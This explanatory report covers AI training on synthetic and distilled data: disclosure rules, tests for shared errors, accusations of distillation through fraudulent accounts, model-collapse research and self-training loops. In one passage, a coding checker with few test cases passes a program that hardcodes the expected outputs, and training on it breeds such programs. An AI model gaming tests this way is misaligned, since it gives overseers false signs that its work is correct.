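Inflection AI, a smaller company, was more specific about the kind of data. Its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists datasets generated using "synthetic distilled data". This suggests distillation, though Inflection's answer on sources doesn't identify the teacher model.

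xAI sued California at the end of December 2025, three days before the law took effect. As Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported, the company argued that its datasets are trade secrets and derive their value from being secret. It also claims that the law is too vague and forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. California replies that it asks only for general facts about a product and that xAI hasn't identified a trade secret it would have to publish.

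In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win (Insurance Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI appealed. In July the Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about these systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later.

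The law remains in force in the meantime, and xAI has posted a summary that names broad groups of data. If California wins, developers would still have to publish such summaries, but the summaries wouldn't reveal the proportions of each group unless the state demanded far more detail than developers now give. At the November hearing, one of the judges asked what would limit the state's power to demand it.

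### The reports about o1 and OpenAI's next model

In August 2024 the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI was using a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry to generate training data for its next flagship model, codenamed Orion. OpenAI released a version of Strawberry as o1 the following month and Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

OpenAI later confirmed the general practice. When it launched GPT-4.5, it wrote that it had developed ways to train larger models with data derived from smaller ones. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used o3, a successor to o1, to create teaching material for the new model. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI named the "o-series" as a source, which could include o1, o3 or both. For GPT-6 Astra, it named three GPT-5 models.

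The press report was therefore right that OpenAI's reasoning models were producing data for later models. Its claim that o1 produced data for Orion is likely but unconfirmed, because OpenAI didn't name the smaller models that produced data for GPT-4.5. A forecaster who gave the report a 70% chance of being true in 2024 could reasonably raise that estimate now, but not to 100%.

### Testing whether two models make the same mistakes

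If a developer doesn't disclose its training data, outsiders can look for traces of another model in its model's behaviour. The best-known trace is a model giving the wrong name for itself. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because a model can learn the name from the many ChatGPT conversations copied onto the web.

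Shared mistakes about obscure facts are harder to explain away. Two models that both know when a town was founded could have learned it from the same encyclopedia. If both give the same wrong year, one may have learned it from the other. Li, whose recall test appeared earlier as a way to estimate size, turned this idea into a measure:

**shared-error rate = questions with the same wrong answer ÷ questions both models got wrong**

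The calculation leaves out refusals. If two models both get 50 questions wrong and give the same wrong answer to 20 of them, the rate is 0.40. Li used the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6, such as the founding year of Eliot, Maine. For pairs of models from different companies with at least ten questions that both got wrong, the median rate was zero and the mean was 0.02.

Li treats a rate of at least 0.30, together with a large overlap in correct answers, as a sign that two models share a base model. A rate between 0.10 and 0.30 suggests a looser relationship, such as further training or distillation. The models look independent if the rate is below 0.10.

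| Pair | Shared-error rate | Number of shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | 0.89 | 9 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-pro | 0.56 | Not given here |
| ERNIE 4.5 and each of four other companies' models | 0.36 to 0.50 | At least 10 each |
| GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 0.38 | 21 |
| GPT-5-pro and Kimi K2.6 | 0.32 | 22 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Below 0.10 | 11 to 48 |

The first row is a useful control, because Anthropic itself described Opus 4.1 as a post-training update of Opus 4.

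ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, shows the strongest sign of distillation between companies. It shared wrong answers with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, a Mistral model and Qwen-Max. Li interprets this as heavy training on a mixture of other models' outputs, since no single teacher model would explain all four matches. But the test can't distinguish deliberate distillation from accidental collection, and Baidu could have collected much of that text from the web without choosing the models that wrote it.

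It also can't show which of two models was trained on the other's output. Llama 3.1 70B had rates of at least 0.30 with Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-4.1 nano, among others. Li attributes this to many developers using Llama to generate synthetic data in 2024. That would be surprising for Google and OpenAI, which have strong models of their own, although OpenAI's recent EU summaries mention unnamed third-party models. Alternatively, Llama's output may have spread so widely online that everyone's training data included some of it.

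The two pairs involving GPT-5 rest on very few answers. GPT-5 and Grok 4 matched on eight of 21 shared misses, a rate of 0.38, and the other pair matched on seven of 22, a rate of 0.32. At the average rate of 0.02, two unrelated models would match on about 0.4 of 21 questions, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Flawed questions are a better explanation. Strong models answer most ordinary questions correctly, so an unusual share of their misses may come from questions where the answer key is wrong or the web repeats a common error. If six of the eight matches between GPT-5 and Grok 4 came from such questions, removing them would leave two matches in 15, a rate of 0.13.

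This is a realistic concern, because some flawed questions may still be in this comparison. Li removed 89 of them from the full test after outside criticism, but the comparison uses 400 questions, which is how many tiers 5 and 6 had before the removal. Li writes that both pairs deserve further study and that neither is strong enough evidence to rule out an innocent explanation.

A low rate does not prove independence either. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 have rates below 0.10, and Li classifies them as separately retrained, but OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-5 generated training data for GPT-5.2. That data may have consisted of code, mathematics or safety examples, which would not pass on a wrong founding year. The test can detect copied facts but may completely miss copied skills, which a rival is more likely to want.

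### Accusations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
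| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It alleges that the developers bought access through resellers, which spread the traffic across many accounts. It traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, and says some of the data pointed to specific researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the resulting model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

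Anthropic is well placed to know who used its service, and the details are specific enough for the developers to dispute. But it published totals and descriptions without the logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also has an interest in the conclusion. In the same post, it argues that China's progress depends partly on American models and that this dependence strengthens the case for restricting chip exports.

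None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Their silence doesn't establish that the accusation is true, especially when a response could have legal consequences.

OpenAI has made similar accusations. In January 2025 it said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and in February 2026 it told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to do so. DeepSeek answered the first accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately put OpenAI's output into the pretraining data of R1's base model, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The reply is plausible, and it shows how accidental collection can look like distillation. The reply doesn't cover DeepSeek's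 later models or its alleged use of Claude.

The number of exchanges is hard to interpret without comparing it to the amount of data used at the relevant stage of training. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 26 billion tokens, or 0.09% of the 29.2 trillion that MiniMax used to pretrain M2. Long coding sessions of 20,000 tokens each would raise that to 0.9%. Either total is tiny for pretraining, but 13 million exchanges is very large for post-training, at 16 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude equal less than a fifth of the number of R1 fine-tuning examples.

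An exchange with a model does not always become a training example. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Claude would then have served as a verifier for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's model would have trained on its own attempts. A headline about distillation would wrongly suggest that it trained on Claude's answers.

### What is still undisclosed

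Developers' wide use of generated data is well documented. Open developers have published quantities, and OpenAI and Google have named some of the models that produced theirs. For the leading closed models, developers have not disclosed what share of the training data other models wrote or what difference it made. To measure the difference, a developer would have to train two otherwise similar models, one with the generated data and one without. None of these filings or cards contains such a comparison.

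A bare report that a new model "trained on AI output" therefore adds almost no information, since the same report could be made whether the synthetic share was 2% or 80%. A report that half the tokens were synthetic would be more informative, provided its source could know the figure and made clear which stage of training the figure covered and whether it counted repeated tokens.

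## What training on generated data does to a model

Leading developers confirm that they train on generated data, but their documents don't show how much it helps. Published experiments get different results, mostly because they differ in what else was in the training data and what was used to check it. In some, models that train on their predecessors' output get steadily worse. In others, generated text cuts the training a model needs by a factor of five or more, or raises a small model's mathematics score above GPT-4o's.

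### Refitting a bell curve

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse in two stages. Early on, a model loses information about rare cases, the "tails" of the data. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

Both stages can happen to a model with only two parameters, a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A researcher measures 100 people, fits a bell curve, draws 100 imaginary heights from it, fits a new curve to those, and repeats.

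If the researcher uses maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable, the estimated variance (the square of the standard deviation) is slightly too small on average. This is because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With n samples per round:

**expected variance after k rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^k**

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a round. After 100 rounds, it is about 37% of the original (0.99^100), which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 cm. In the original population, one person in 740 is taller than two metres. On the final curve, the proportion would be about one in three million if the mean were still 170 cm. Each round also adds a small error to the mean, which is typically off by about 8 cm after 100 rounds.

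Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias in the variance estimate, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the variance still collapses to zero. Each estimate is off by about 14%, and a 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 98% of the variance. After 100 rounds, a typical run has about 36% left, while a few runs with very high variance keep the average unchanged.

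This kind of collapse is slow when samples are large. With a million samples per round, the variance would take a million rounds to fall to 37%. Suresh and colleagues found something similar for a model that learns only how often each word occurs. Such a model forgets a word permanently the first time the word is missing from a round's sample. For rare words, their formula gives these approximate chances of survival:

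| Occurrences in the original text | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 86% |

In *Position*, a critical review of 28 papers on model collapse, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) applied a similar calculation to the amount of text that exists. They concluded that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse.

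These calculations include only the errors that come from finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues list two other sources of error. A network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best fit. More samples don't remove either error, so we can't tell from the toy models how fast a real language model would deteriorate.

### Language models trained on their own text

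Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had it generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the articles. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and used it to generate another, continuing for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

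The researchers measured perplexity on real test articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data for each generation, the model got only slightly worse.

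Some of the text became absurd. In one example from Shumailov and colleagues, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help, and it doubled the perplexity compared with the original.

The experiment used a small model and only fine-tuned it. It generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out rare phrasing from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of the paper, the later models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

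Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in the literature. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased at all, but another team disagreed after looking at the same graph, because the error had stopped growing.

### Adding generated data instead of replacing the original

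That second team, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, had raised a more basic objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In most of the early experiments, each round's generated data replaced all earlier data, whereas real developers can keep their old data. The team compared the two approaches by training language models and other generative models. To explain the results, they analysed linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features.

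Let d be the number of features, T the number of examples added per round, and σ² the variance of the noise. Earlier work had shown that with replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n:

**error when replacing = n × σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1)**

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if the data accumulates instead, the error is:

**error when accumulating = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²) × σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1)**

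The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. The newest batch in round n makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise shifts the fitted weights by 1/n as much, and the squared error by 1/n². With 10 features, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the errors are:

| Round | Replace | Replace with a growing generated dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
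| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The middle column is a control in which each model trains only on the previous model's output, but the dataset is as large as the accumulated one. The error grows much more slowly than with ordinary replacement but has no upper limit, so the benefit of accumulating doesn't come only from having more examples.

The language-model experiments show the same contrast. The team pretrained small models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model wrote a new dataset of the same size, and the next model started from scratch. These are the losses on held-out stories:

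| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulating | Round 4, replacing | Round 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| About 125 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not reported |

Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely ones, so each dataset has less variety than the model that wrote it could produce. Replacing earlier data with these datasets then does far more damage than it would at a higher temperature.

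The small improvement from accumulation is weak evidence that generated stories teach a model anything. Each new model made one pass through a larger dataset, so it also trained for longer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even the "real" stories, so the original data was unusually simple and uniform. The accumulation runs also lasted only about five rounds.

In an image experiment in the same paper, accumulation worked less well. The error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses became rarer in the generated faces.

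### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, dispute how reassuring it is to keep the original data. They asked whether a model trained on a mixture keeps improving as the dataset grows. For linear regression with many more examples than features, they found approximately:

**error = σ²d ÷ n + p²c²**

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the generated share, and c² measures how far the generated examples deviate from the real relationship. Only the first term shrinks as the dataset grows. With 100 features, a noise variance of 1 and poor generated data (c² = 1), the formula gives:

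| Examples | All real | 1% generated | 10% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

Using 100 times as many examples reduces the error to a hundredth when all the data is real, but only halves it when 10% is generated. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore warn that even 1% generated data can cause collapse, by which they mean that larger datasets eventually stop helping. In the table, 1% has little effect until the dataset is very large.

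They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on simple stories. Adding stories generated by this model to the training data slowed later models' improvement, even though the generated text was coherent. The theory also predicts that generated data can harm bigger models more. In tests with only generated stories, deeper models did better than shallower ones with up to about 10 billion tokens, but worse beyond about 30 billion.

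This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who showed that error stays below a limit over many rounds. Dohmatob and colleagues showed that error can't fall to zero when the generated share is fixed. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that, in its statistical model, training only on generated data always leads to collapse, and a mixture stays close to the original only if the developer chooses the generated amount carefully.

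The strong-collapse comparison is also harsh on generated data, because it sets a mixture against an equally large dataset of real examples, which a developer may not have. Suppose the developer has only 10,000 real examples, which give an error of 0.0100. By the same formula, adding 10,000 generated examples lowers the error to 0.0075 if c² = 0.01, but raises it to about 0.26 if c² = 1. So generated data can help when it is accurate enough. The formula assumes that the generator's errors are unrelated to the noise in the developer's real examples. That could be true of a teacher that learned from other data, but not of a model that learned only from those 10,000 examples.

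### Repeated pretraining of capable models

Most collapse experiments used tiny models, so their results might not apply to capable ones. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* with OLMo-2, an open model family whose pretraining text is also public. They had the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions each generate a billion tokens, continued pretraining each model on its own output, and repeated this for three rounds. The models generated text either from an empty prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

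With an empty prompt, the average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading were:

| Round | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 63.6 |

Over the three rounds, perplexity on the original pretraining text rose from 11.0 to 11.8 for the smaller model and from 9.6 to 10.2 for the larger one. Giving the models 64 real tokens to continue slowed the smaller model's decline, to 59.0 after three rounds, but didn't reverse it.

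The researchers also tried three filters, keeping only the generated texts that the model rated most, moderately or least predictable. None of these filters raised the average above the starting score. This is unsurprising, since the same model generated and rated the texts.

Continued training can harm a model whatever text is used, so the team ran controls with a billion tokens of existing text. A carefully selected mix raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 60.6. The 13-billion-parameter model fell 0.2 points, to 65.1, after training on text from the original pretraining mix, compared with 0.8 points after one round of training on its own text. Most of the 0.8-point drop therefore seems to come from the generated text.

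A loss of one or two points is much milder than the collapse into text about jackrabbits. But the scores fell in every round, and a billion tokens is very little next to the trillions in the original pretraining. When GPT-4o compared the original pretraining text with the smaller model's output, it chose the original in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the self-improvement reported in other studies probably comes from human-designed steps that bring in outside information.

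### Rewriting web text

Developers who use generated text in pretraining often have a model rewrite existing documents. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published controlled study of this practice considered here. It covers more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model generated three kinds of text. It rewrote web pages in clear, encyclopedia-like English, rewrote others as questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters based on keywords from web pages. Here is how models trained on each mixture compared with models trained only on web text:

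| Training text | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No clear improvement |
| One-third rewritten, two-thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times fewer tokens, for large datasets |
| Two-thirds rewritten, one-third web | About as good as one-third rewritten |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Worse |

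In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was around 30%. The best share of generated textbooks was often under 5% for the smallest models and datasets. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was more useful than text from a 3-billion one, but text from a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse.

A saving in training tokens isn't the same as a saving in compute, because someone has to generate the text. Suppose a fivefold saving lets a 1-billion-parameter model reach a given loss with 20 billion tokens instead of 100 billion:

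| | Web text only | One-third rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 6.0 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Reading and rewriting pages with a 7-billion model | None | 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Total | 6.0 × 10^20 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP |

The total saving is about a factor of two. It would be closer to five for a much larger model, because training would take more compute while rewriting would take the same amount.

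A leading developer can expect smaller gains than Kang and colleagues reported, because they compared the mixtures with unfiltered web pages. Part of the benefit probably came from cleaning up those pages, which ordinary filtering also does. They measured loss on English text, without code or mathematics, and didn't directly test performance on useful tasks. The biggest speed-ups also depend on extrapolating curves beyond the largest training runs.

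The study's results still count against the broadest warnings about collapse. For a mixture with one-third generated encyclopedia-style text, the fitted curves predict a lower final loss than for web text alone, while the strong-collapse theory predicts a higher one. The reason for the gain is unclear. Judging by word frequencies, the raw web pages resembled the test text more closely than the generated text did, so a better match to the test doesn't explain it. The study also covered only one round, so it can't show what would happen if each new model were trained on web text rewritten by the previous one.

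### DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

Training a model on its own output produces the clearest gains when a program can check the answers. DeepSeek-R1 is a well-documented example. The figures here are from the January 2025 version of DeepSeek's paper.

DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 using reinforcement learning, without human examples of reasoning. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program checked them by comparing final answers with known ones in mathematics and by running code against test cases. During training, the model's average single-attempt score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

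R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore trained a new version that began with a few thousand readable examples. That version wrote the 600,000 checked solutions in the training set described earlier, which DeepSeek used for both the final R1 and six smaller Qwen and Llama models. The smaller models had no reinforcement learning of their own. Some of their results were:

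| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models show the benefit of learning from a stronger model. One learned from its own automatically checked attempts over more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and scored 47.0%. The other learned from R1's checked solutions and scored 72.6%. Better-tuned reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap, but distillation clearly took less compute for a small model.

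The smallest model's results show why one benchmark isn't enough to judge a model. With 1.5 billion parameters, it easily beat GPT-4o on AIME, a mathematics competition, but scored far below it on science questions, where guessing gives 25%. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, and the 2024 problems were online before Qwen's developers finished these base models. Some of those problems may have been in the training data, though that wouldn't explain why distillation did so much better than reinforcement learning on the same base model.

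### What separates the gains from the losses

| Experiment | Source of outside information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m, no original text kept | None in the training text | Perplexity up by 20 to 28 points |
| OPT-125m, 10% kept | Some original text | Slightly worse |
| Small story models, accumulating | All the original text | Stable or slightly better |
| OLMo-2, three rounds | At most a short real prompt | Down by 0.9 to 2.2 points |
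| One-third rewritten web text | Web text and the pages behind the rewrites | 5 to 10 times fewer tokens |
| R1-Zero | Known answers and test cases | AIME up from 15.6% to 71.0% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | R1's checked solutions | 72.6% on AIME |

Keeping the original data mainly keeps models from getting worse. It gives each new model a fixed reference, so errors from earlier rounds can't dominate. Large gains came instead from a teacher with knowledge or skills the student lacked, or from a check that separated good output from bad.

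A teacher model doesn't have to be stronger overall than the model that learns from it. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied several developers who each have some private data and also train on text that all their models have put online. They found that a model can benefit from private data it never saw, because traces of it appear in the other models' output, but that the models also become more alike. Training on web text from many AI systems is therefore different from training a model only on its own output, though the loss of variety is still a problem.

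Keeping only correct answers can still skew the training set toward easy problems. Suppose a model attempts each problem eight times and succeeds 90% of the time on easy problems and 5% of the time on hard ones. It will produce an average of 7.2 correct solutions to each easy problem and 0.4 to each hard one. Unless the developer limits the number kept per problem, the training set will contain an average of 18 times as many solutions to an easy problem as to a hard one, and the model will mostly train on problems it can already solve.

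One way to counter this is to generate problems aimed at a model's weaknesses. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to estimate which skills a model has mastered from the questions it gets wrong. It then generates new problems from those failures, with added randomness so that they aren't all the most predictable kind.

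### Can a model learn anything new from its own output?

A common objection is that a model can't learn anything new from its own output, because everything in that output was already in the model. This is essentially right for unchecked text. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that rewording or resampling a dataset can't add information about the world that both the dataset and the model doing the rewording lack. The OLMo-2 experiment is consistent with this.

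Checking generated answers is different because the information about which ones are correct comes from outside the model. Suppose a model gives four different answers to a problem, each a quarter of the time. An answer key identifies the correct one, which adds 2 bits of information that the model's answers didn't contain. After training on the correct answer, the model gives it more often and may also apply the method that produced it to other problems.

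Checked solutions add little information. At 2 bits each, R1's 600,000 would contribute 1.2 million bits, which would fit in 600,000 parameters if a model stores about 2 bits per parameter. Checking answers can show which methods work, but it can't supply large numbers of facts, such as the founding years of a million towns. This may help explain why models of a given size have improved so much more at reasoning than at recalling facts.

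A check can also help without adding facts. The rules of a proof checker may already be in the model's training data, and a proof follows from its axioms. But finding the proof can take thousands of attempts. Once the model has trained on it, similar proofs may take only a few. The data-processing inequality limits information, not the computation needed to use it, so it doesn't rule out this improvement.

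How much a verifier helps depends on its errors and on how often the model is right to begin with. This table shows the share of kept answers that are correct:

| Verifier | Model right 25% of the time | Model right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1% |
| Accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones | 76% | 9% |
| Never accepts a wrong answer | 100% | 100% |

The imperfect verifier works well on moderately hard problems. On the hardest ones, 91% of the answers it accepts are wrong, so training on them would reinforce mistakes. A developer therefore needs a more accurate verifier as the problems get harder.

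Programs that check mathematics and code can be very accurate, but they may test less than the developer wants. A checker that compares only final answers accepts a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. If a coding problem has only three test cases, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass, and training on it will make the model more likely to write such programs.

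## Judging progress from a data loop

A report that a developer has a synthetic-data loop would be a sign of rapid progress if the loop's gains compounded, with each generation of models speeding up development of the next. Some people who follow AI closely argue that the gains will compound.

### The case for compounding

Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a December 2024 post titled *Phi-4*, after Microsoft announced the small model of that name. Phi-4 had learned largely from text generated by GPT-4 models and matched GPT-4o on some difficult benchmarks. Hoogland expected the pattern to continue: "GPT-5 is being taught by o1; GPT-6 will teach itself." In this loop, the developer uses extra computation once, for example by generating several answers and keeping the best, and the next model learns to produce answers of that quality with less computation.

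Hoogland concluded that anyone without access to a leading 2024 model would struggle to train the next one, and that the gap would widen. After a reader objected that an open model might serve nearly as well, Hoogland softened the claim, saying that progress would need more and more input from the previous generation of models, open or closed, and that computing power for generating text would become the scarce resource.

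In January 2025 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that much of the point of a reasoning model like o1 was "to generate training data for the next model". In this account, o1 searches at length until it finds a correct solution, then the developer cuts out the dead ends and trains the successor on what remains. The successor then needs less search for that kind of problem, so the same amount of search can solve harder ones. The loop is meant to get around the diminishing returns that longer search alone soon brings. Branwen also cautioned that, until the gains carried over to very different tasks, this kind of training might prove to be a one-time trick for raising benchmark scores.

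OpenAI's disclosures support part of the prediction, since GPT-5 models produced data for GPT-6 Astra. But those were earlier models teaching a later one, not a model teaching itself. Another reader of Hoogland's post had drawn the same distinction, pointing out that Phi-4 learned from a stronger teacher and so wasn't evidence that self-teaching is possible.

For gains to compound, four things have to be true:

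- The generated data is better than the data it replaces.
- Each successor is better at producing data, as well as at passing tests.
- Checking keeps pace as the problems get harder.
- The gains reach tasks that have no verifier.

### Is the generated data better?

The best evidence that a data loop can improve a model comes from tasks with exact checks. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes OPT-Zero, a model that writes its own optimisation problems and learns to solve them, with optimisation software as the verifier. OPT-Zero averaged 81.6% on six benchmarks without using expert-written examples, beating most methods that used them. The average was 68.0% when the reward for solving problems was a simple right or wrong, so the design of the reward mattered a great deal even with an exact verifier.

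*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics problems it had generated with the same model trained on human-labelled ones. The human data gave better results on six of ten benchmarks, including olympiad problems (48.0% against 44.6%). But training on generated problems first and human ones afterwards beat training on human data alone by 2.35 points.

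### Musk's plan to rewrite the training corpus

Elon Musk proposed replacing far more on 21 June 2025, when he wrote that xAI would use its next Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling in gaps and removing mistakes, and then retrain on the result (post reproduced by LatestLY). He had sounded warier in January, when he compared synthetic data to a model writing an essay and grading it itself, Fortune (2025) reported.

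Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* gives his fuller description from September. Grok would reason at length about a web page, book or PDF, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and write a corrected version.

Correcting a mostly accurate source is difficult because a model that rarely changes true statements can still add more errors than it removes. Suppose an encyclopedia contains 1,000 statements, 10 of them false. A model that fixes 80% of the false statements but wrongly changes 2% of the true ones would remove 8 errors and add about 20, leaving about 22 instead of 10. The corrector's bias matters too. According to The Decoder, an xAI employee told Grok in February 2025 to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI said the change was unauthorised.

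The visible result of the plan was Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that went live on 27 October 2025. Musk said Grok had worked through the top million Wikipedia articles, using the rest of the public internet to correct and extend them. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia often copied Wikipedia almost entirely and was error-prone where it differed. Grokipedia is therefore poor evidence that the rewriting improved on the original, though the text xAI uses for training might be better than the text it published.

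xAI has not shown that it retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists public data, "data generated internally" and data that the company has the rights to use. In its EU summary for the same model, xAI (2026) names scientific text, legal documents, social media posts and source code among the public material. Neither description mentions a rewritten corpus, although internally generated data could include one. If xAI does use rewritten text, it probably mixes it with originals, which worked better than rewritten text alone in the experiments by Kang and colleagues.

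### Does the successor produce better data?

A model can get better at solving problems without getting better at writing useful ones. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure usefulness directly in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. Their measure, epiplexity, is roughly the model's total prediction error when it first sees the data, minus its total error on the same data after training. If the error on a million tokens falls from 3 bits per token to 1, the data held about 2 million bits that the model could learn. Repetitive text scores near zero because the model predicts it from the start, and so do random digits, because the model never learns to predict them.

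Liu and colleagues compared coding tasks written by different models and found that stronger models wrote tasks with more to learn, which supports the compounding argument. But when a model trained on its own tasks over repeated rounds, the amount to learn fluctuated sharply instead of rising. The experiments were small, and they caution that the measure is new and that learnable data isn't always useful.

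One cause of stagnation is that models drift towards trivial or repetitive tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), an influential example of self-play, a model writes coding tasks and learns to solve them, while a program runs the code to check the answers. The model improved at both mathematics and coding without outside training examples, but it also tended to write trivial problems, such as programs that return their input unchanged.

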